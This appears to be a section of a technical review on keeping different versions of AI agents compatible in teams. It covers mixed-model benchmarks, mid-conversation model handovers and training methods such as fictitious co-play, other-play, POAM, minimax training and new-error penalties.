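Gaia2 is a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated mobile apps. In its team mode, a main agent plans the work and sends instructions to other agents, each of which operates one app. Andrews, Benhalloum and colleagues (2025), in *ARE*, tried all four ways of assigning two models, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 4 Sonnet, to these roles. The scores are averages over three runs, with standard errors:

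| Main agent | App agents | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama | 8.5% ± 1.7 |
| Claude | Llama | 16.2% ± 0.7 |
| Llama | Claude | 18.3% ± 0.7 |
| Claude | Claude | 29.3% ± 2.9 |

These labels follow the paper's table, but its text swaps the two middle scores. *Gaia2* (2026), a later paper on the benchmark, contains the same inconsistency. An operator therefore can't use the results to decide which role to upgrade first.

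The disagreement doesn't affect whether the gains are additive. Upgrading one role adds 7.7 points and upgrading the other adds 9.8, so if the gains were additive, upgrading both would give 8.5 + 7.7 + 9.8 = 26.0%. The actual score is 3.3 points higher, but the standard error of that difference is about 3.5 points, so the results are consistent with additive gains.

If both roles must instead succeed independently, the two mixed scores predict 16.2 × 18.3 / 8.5 = 34.9% for the all-Claude team, which is higher than its actual score. The first assumption suggests that mixing hurts slightly and the second that it helps slightly, but chance could explain either effect. Both mixed teams did far better than the all-Llama team, so there is no sign that the models work badly together. This is expected, because the models had no shared habits to disrupt, and the result measures the effect of combining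 models of different ability.

### Handing over a conversation

An operator may also replace a model partway through a conversation, for instance because an upgrade arrives or a service fails. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues had one model start each conversation and another write the last reply. They tested every ordered pair of nine models, with 200 conversations per benchmark, and measured

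$$\Delta_{A \to B} = \text{score}(A \text{ starts}, B \text{ finishes}) - \text{score}(B \text{ throughout})$$

In Multi-IF, users add instructions over three turns, and success means satisfying all of them. The effect of a handover on this benchmark ranged from about −8 to +13 percentage points. It was statistically significant for 18 of the 72 handovers between different models, when about four would be expected by chance.

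These differences use only the second model's own score as a baseline. Comparing the mixture with both models gives a different impression:

| Starts | Finishes | Starter alone | Mixed | Finisher alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5-nano | 46.5% | 46.5% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.3% | 35.4% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | 35.9% | 51.0% | 50.0% |
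| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 44.4% | 35.9% |

The first two rows show the extremes, +13 and −8. Neither mixture did worse than both of its models did alone. GPT-5-nano did better with two turns by a stronger model, and Claude Haiku did worse with two turns by a weaker one. Differences in ability are enough to explain both results.

The Gemini rows are the closest to a version upgrade because they pair an older and a newer model from one product line. When the newer model took over a conversation from the older one, it did about as well as if it had written the whole conversation. On CoQA, a benchmark of questions about a passage, the same handover lowered the score by 1.5 points out of 100, which is borderline evidence of a small loss. These models hadn't trained as a team either, so the comparison tests only how well a newer model can continue an older one's text.

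One CoQA result looks more like real incompatibility. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 77.4 alone and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 78.4, but the score was 74.9 when DeepSeek finished conversations that Claude had started. DeepSeek still had the passage, so it hadn't lost any information. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that a model sometimes stays consistent with earlier answers instead of checking the passage again. But a single drop of this size is weak evidence when it is picked from so many pairs.

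They also tried to predict each handover's effect by adding one number for the starting model and another for the finishing model. These predictions explained 70% of the variation on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF for pairs left out of the fit, so most of the effect doesn't depend on the particular combination. The remainder, at most 4.4 points on Multi-IF, includes sampling error and may include incompatibilities between particular models.

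Even a new model with no teammates may have to use text that another model wrote, because many agents keep notes from earlier work. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) recommends testing the new model on the old notes before the switch and completely rebuilding the index that the agent uses to search them. If information goes missing, then before choosing a repair the operator should find out whether the problem is in writing, retrieving or reading the notes.

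None of these experiments mixes early and late checkpoints of one jointly trained language-model team. TeamTR would make this fairly easy. An experimenter could save all three agents at stages 20 and 40, give them identical formats and run the six mixed teams without further training. If a mixed team scored below the stage-20 team, that would be evidence that the agents had learned habits their earlier versions couldn't follow.

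## Other ways to keep versions working together, and their costs

Heterogeneous League Training (HLT) needs stored copies of a team's earlier policies and, during play, a description of which teammates run them. Other methods need less or different information about old teammates. Researchers developed nearly all of these methods for partners that have never interacted, so most evidence about how they handle upgrades is indirect.

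### Training with partners from many runs

Fictitious co-play trains one agent with a large pool of frozen partners. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, first trained 32 agents separately, each playing Overcooked with copies of itself. They saved three versions of each: the untrained network, the version that reached half the final reward, and the finished one. They then froze all 96 policies and trained a new agent to maximise

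$$\mathbb{E}_{p \sim P}\big[J(\pi, p)\big]$$

where p is a partner drawn from the pool P, with equal chances for all.

HLT draws its old teammates from one run, so they differ in skill but may share most of their conventions. In fictitious co-play, teammates from separate runs have different conventions, and checkpoints from the same run differ in skill. The new agent's training doesn't continue any of the 32 runs, so the pool contains no earlier version of that agent.

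Strouse and colleagues also trained agents without the unfinished checkpoints. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per episode in five kitchens:

| Test partner | All three checkpoints | Finished partners only | Finished partners, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of a human player | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Unfamiliar trained agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

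An agent trained only with experts delivered one soup when paired with an untrained cook, although more than eight were possible. Much of the damage from weak teammates is therefore avoidable. Teiletche and colleagues, however, found that adding checkpoints barely changed an agent's score with its worst partner. Most likely, an agent trained with checkpoints learns to cope with incompetent partners, which raises its average score, but not with a competent partner that follows an unfamiliar convention.

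The benefit also appeared with human partners. In a study with 114 participants, teams of a person and a fictitious co-play agent delivered more soup than teams of a person and any of three standard kinds of agent, including one trained on human play.

The 32 preliminary runs require extra computation, but saving checkpoints doesn't. Strouse and colleagues warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large pool of partners. Their test partners included agents at different stages of training, but none was an earlier version of the agent being tested. An engineer planning an upgrade could add the installed policy to the pool, but would need to sample it much more often than the other partners, because with equal sampling it would appear in only about 1% of episodes.

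### Removing arbitrary conventions

Other-play tries to stop agents from adopting conventions that a stranger couldn't guess. Hu and colleagues train a pair of policies to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big]$$

where Φ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping two identical levers. In practice, each agent plays every episode under its own random relabelling. It can't learn to rely on "the third lever", because its partner's third lever may be a different one.

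Suppose two agents each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Ordinary training settles on one of the nine, so two separately trained agents match about one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Other-play settles on the 0.9 lever, the only one that both agents can identify without having trained together.

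In the card game Hanabi, the relabellings are the 120 permutations of the five card colours (*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, 2022). Other-play raised the average score between separately trained agents from 2.52 to 15.32 out of 25, and from 17.65 to 22.07 for agents that also learned to predict which cards were playable. Agents' scores with their own partners changed by no more than 0.04 points. With 20 human players, an other-play agent averaged 15.75 and an ordinary agent averaged 9.15.

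Other-play needs no information about old teammates, but it assumes that they learned in the same way. If an installed robot always pulls the third lever, worth 1 point, and the engineer replaces its partner with a robot trained by other-play, the new robot pulls the 0.9-point lever and the pair scores 0. Adopting other-play could therefore cause a clash at the first upgrade, even if it prevented clashes at later ones.

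Other-play also doesn't prevent every later clash. Versions from one continuing run usually inherit the same choice among equal options, so other-play is most useful to developers who train each release from scratch. It can't help when a team switches from a lever with a reward of 0.8 to one with a reward of 1.0, because those levers aren't interchangeable. Hu and colleagues tested finished agents from separate runs, not successive versions. The agents used four network designs, and coordination was nearly perfect among those with the simplest networks but worse among those with more complicated ones.

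The designer also has to know the game's symmetries, which are computationally hard to discover, as *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) points out. Its alternative trains a series of policies at the same time, each learning to play with the one a level below, and gets competitive results without a list of symmetries. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn a wider class of symmetries instead. In Hanabi, policies trained with 11 learned symmetries averaged 23.59 points when one of those symmetries transformed the partner's policy.

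Researchers have begun to apply the same ideas to language models. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) uses games much like the lever game, with two equally good conventions and a safe fallback.

### Working out how a teammate behaves

An agent can also watch its teammates and adapt to them. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* introduced POAM (policy optimization with agent modeling) for teams in which the learner controls a varying number of members. In each training episode, N of the team's M agents run the policy being trained, and the rest come from teams trained by other algorithms.

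Each POAM agent has a network that condenses what it has seen and done so far into a list of numbers, e. During training, two more networks use e to predict what the teammates observe and do. Training minimises

$$\|\hat{o}(e) - o\|^2 - \log p(a \mid e)$$

where o and a are the teammates' actual observations and actions, and ô(e) is the predicted observation. The agent's policy receives e as an extra input. POAM agents therefore infer the kind of description that HLT agents have to be given.

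A simple game shows why several newcomers need to train together. Three agents each choose 0 or 1, and they win a round if exactly one of them chooses 1. Outsiders choose 1 a third of the time. A lone newcomer with two outsiders wins 4/9 of rounds whatever it does, so it learns nothing useful. If two copies of it then join one outsider, they might both always choose 1 and never win. Two newcomers who train together can learn that one should always choose 0 and the other 1, which wins 2/3 of rounds. In the experiment, POAM scored 48.9 out of an expected maximum of 50, and copies of the lone newcomer scored 22.5. An engineer who upgrades two robots in a team should therefore train them together, alongside the old ones.

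POAM finished with a higher return than the alternatives on three of five larger tasks. All its scores fell with teammates from new training runs, but on three tasks it was still significantly better than the same method without the inferred description. None of those teammates was an older version of the POAM team. The method has also been tried only with agents that share one policy, and *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* warns that it may do poorly in teams with distinct roles, which would include a team of drones and vehicles.

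The evaluation is easier to reuse than the method. Its M–N score averages the results for every number of newcomers from 1 to M − 1. If applied to versions, it would include the half-old, half-new teams that the frontier-exclusive and frontier-inclusive tests miss when there are four or more types. The separate scores are still worth keeping because the M–N score is an average.

Ni and colleagues give the newcomer several specialist policies instead of one adaptable policy. They group the training partners by compatibility and train one specialist for each group. They also train networks to predict a partner's next goal, such as picking up an onion, with one network for each group and a general one for all partners. During play, the agent finds the group whose network's predictions have been closest to the general network's, and uses that group's specialist.

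This method matched or beat a single policy trained with all the partners in six of seven Overcooked kitchens, and in all seven when the cooks had a limited view. Both methods improved as the pool grew from 5 to 75 partners in one difficult kitchen, but the specialists improved more. Ni and colleagues' timings imply that this method takes about 6 to 11 hours on one graphics processor for a kitchen with three groups, compared with 3 to 4 for the single policy. The test partners were unfamiliar and had different reward functions, and all teams had two players.

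The agent begins each episode with a randomly chosen specialist because it hasn't yet seen how its teammates behave. This is harmless in a cooking game but might be dangerous for a drone flying close to others. If an engineer knows which version each teammate runs, it is better to tell the agent than to make it infer the version. Inference is more useful when devices update at unpredictable times, although an agent that weighs its whole history equally will be slow to notice a change. Ni and colleagues found that a long memory worked best in their cooking game, but their partners didn't change version during play.

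### Preparing for the worst mix of partners

A policy with a good average can still fail badly with one partner. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, train for the least favourable mix of partners:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\beta} \sum_{\sigma} \beta(\sigma)\, U(\pi, \sigma)$$

Here σ is a scenario (a particular set of partners), β(σ) is how often it occurs in training, and U is the policy's expected score in it. The algorithm estimates the score in every scenario, makes the low-scoring scenarios more frequent, updates the policy on the new mix, and repeats.

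They compared this with other ways of choosing partners in two cooking kitchens. The scores below are for unfamiliar partners, averaged over three training runs:

| Partners in training | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| Least favourable mix | 195.7 | 66.0 |
| Mix with the greatest regret | 172.2 | 65.1 |
| Equal shares of the pool | 151.4 | 33.6 |
| The agent's own past policies | 152.2 | 16.7 |
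| Copies of the agent | 117.4 | 6.7 |

Training with an agent's own past policies, the option closest to HLT, gave about the same average score as training with the equal-shares pool but a lower worst-case score. Villin and colleagues didn't test these agents with their own past policies, so the result shows only that such training is poor preparation for the most difficult unfamiliar partners.

The method guarantees the best possible worst-case score for the scenarios used in training. For unfamiliar partners whose action probabilities differ from a training partner's by less than ε in total, the guarantee falls by at most

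$$\frac{\varepsilon\, T^2\, r_{\max}}{2}$$

where T is the number of steps and r_max the largest reward in one step. With 100 steps, rewards of up to 1 and ε = 0.01, that allows a loss of 50 points out of a possible 100. An installed old version can be in the training pool itself, which makes the guarantee more useful for a planned upgrade than for meetings with strangers.

When training concentrates on low scores, a hopeless partner can dominate it. In a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the least favourable opponent always defected, and the agent never learned how to respond to one that cooperated. Villin and colleagues' other version ignores hopeless partners because it uses regret, the gap between the policy's score and the best score any policy could get in that scenario. In the same game, it cut the largest regret from 9.00 to 3.79.

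Calculating regret takes a lot of extra training. Villin and colleagues trained a separate policy for 10 million steps in each scenario to estimate the best possible score. For ten training partners, that is 100 million steps, compared with 40 million for the agent itself. An engineer with several old versions on file could replace that estimate with each version's Ω, and favour the versions with which the mixed team scores furthest below Ω. A near-random early version would then get little weight, because its Ω is close to zero.

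### Penalising new errors

Upgrades can also cause problems for human teammates. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* and a shorter paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (both Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), study people who decide when to follow an AI system's advice. In their example, a doctor has learned to trust a system that is 95% accurate, especially for elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98% but introduces errors for elderly patients, and the doctor follows bad advice because he or she doesn't know about them.

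Their compatibility score is the share of the old system's correct answers that the new system also gets right:

$$C(h_1, h_2) = \frac{\sum_x A(x, h_1(x))\, A(x, h_2(x))}{\sum_x A(x, h_1(x))}$$

where h₁ and h₂ are the old and new systems, and A is 1 if the answer to case x is correct and 0 otherwise. If the old system is right in 80 of 100 cases and the new one is right in 85, including 68 of those 80, then C = 0.85. That sounds high, but a new system whose errors had nothing to do with the old one's would get the same score, because it would be right in 85% of any group of cases. C is therefore best read beside the new system's accuracy.

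In an online game, paid workers labelled objects with help from a system that was right 80% of the time. Halfway through, an update raised its accuracy to 85%. Teams did better if the update introduced no new errors. If it introduced new errors, they did worse than with no update, because the workers had to relearn when to trust the system.

Ordinary retraining doesn't prevent such errors. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000, for three tasks that included predicting deaths in hospital. The larger sample always improved performance, but compatibility ranged from 0.76 down to 0.40. To raise it, they add a penalty to the usual training loss L:

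$$L_c = L(x, y, h_2) + \lambda\, \mathbb{1}[h_1(x) = y]\, L(x, y, h_2)$$

where y is the correct answer and the indicator is 1 if the old system got it right. With λ = 1, an error on such a case counts double. Small increases in compatibility cost little accuracy, but a highly compatible system could be noticeably less accurate. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to individual users, with gains that varied widely from one user group to another.

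These experiments come closer to a partial upgrade than the others, because one member changes version while its partner stays the same. But people can adapt, and the workers' results recovered as they learned the new system's weaknesses. A frozen old policy will keep making the same mistakes with its new teammate.

To use the score for a team of agents, an engineer has to replace correct answers with successful episodes, because a single action in a battle or a kitchen seldom has a known correct answer. The engineer could run the all-old and mixed teams from the same starting positions and calculate

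$$C_{\text{team}} = \frac{\sum_e W_{\text{old}}(e)\, W_{\text{mixed}}(e)}{\sum_e W_{\text{old}}(e)}$$

where W is 1 if the team wins from starting position e. Suppose that the old team wins 60 of 100 games and the mixed team wins 70, but only 45 of the 60 that the old team won. The win rate has risen by 10 points, yet C_team is 0.75, because the upgrade has turned 15 wins into losses. If those 15 games all begin with a damaged drone, the operator should know that before installing the new policy.

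Luck can also turn a win into a loss, so the old team should play the same positions twice. If it wins again in 90% of the positions it won the first time, a mixed team that wins in only 75% of them has probably lost some abilities. If the old team also wins again in only 75%, the upgrade may have changed nothing.

The penalty can be adapted too. In training episodes with old teammates, the learner could maximise the expected value of (1 + λW_old(e))G(e), where G is the return. Success from positions where the old team won would then count for more. This protects the old team's abilities only if old teammates take part in those episodes. Otherwise, the new team could learn to win the same games in a way that old members can't follow. Nobody appears to have tried either adaptation.

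### Choosing a remedy

*Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Hady and colleagues, 2025) recommends stating what changes, when it changes and what adaptation is allowed before judging whether a method can handle the change. For an upgrade, that means knowing which members will keep their old policies, for how long, and whether anyone can still modify those members.

| Remedy | What it needs to know about old teammates | Main cost | Closest test to an upgrade |
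|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | Nothing specific, if the pool is varied enough | Dozens of extra training runs | Partly trained agents from other runs |
| Other-play | That they also trained with other-play | A list of the game's symmetries | Finished agents from other runs |
| POAM | Similar teammates in training, then their behaviour | Extra networks, and time to observe | Teams from other runs |
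| Specialist selection | Similar partners in training, then their behaviour | Several policies, and time to observe | Partners with other reward functions |
| Minimax training | A pool that includes them or similar partners | Repeated scoring of every scenario | Agents from other runs |
| New-error penalty | Where the old version succeeded | Some performance | A new AI version with the same human partner |

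Upgrading every device at once avoids mixtures and is the simplest choice where it is possible. The devices can download the new policy at different times, keep running the old one until all of them are ready, and then switch when they receive a shared signal. This requires a reliable signal and enough storage on each device for two policies. It also delays the upgrade until the slowest device is ready, so it fails if one device can never be updated.

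Training for mixed versions makes sense when mixtures will last. Let m be the share of its working life that the team spends mixed. If special training raises the mixed team's score by g and lowers the all-new team's score by c, it pays for itself in performance when

$$m\,g > (1 - m)\,c$$

If compatibility training gains 20 points when the team is mixed and loses 2 when it isn't, it raises average performance only if the team is mixed more than 9% of the time. A three-day rollout of a yearly release falls far below that threshold, but a fleet in which some robots can't receive updates easily exceeds it. If a clash could injure someone, the worst mixture matters more than the average, and even a short rollout may justify the training.

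The engineer should train with the stored old policies before using computing time on a pool of unfamiliar policies. A varied pool becomes worthwhile if the team will also work with versions that nobody kept, or with agents from another developer.

Aligning the newcomer with the policy it replaces suits an operator who must replace a policy now, for example because a supplier has withdrawn a model, and can continue training the team afterwards. It needs only records of the old policy's behaviour and a fairly short period of imitation. But the newcomer also copies the old policy's mistakes. Bansal and colleagues noted the same problem with penalties that encourage imitation, and one of their variants imitates the old system only where it was right. An engineer could similarly leave out episodes that the old team lost.
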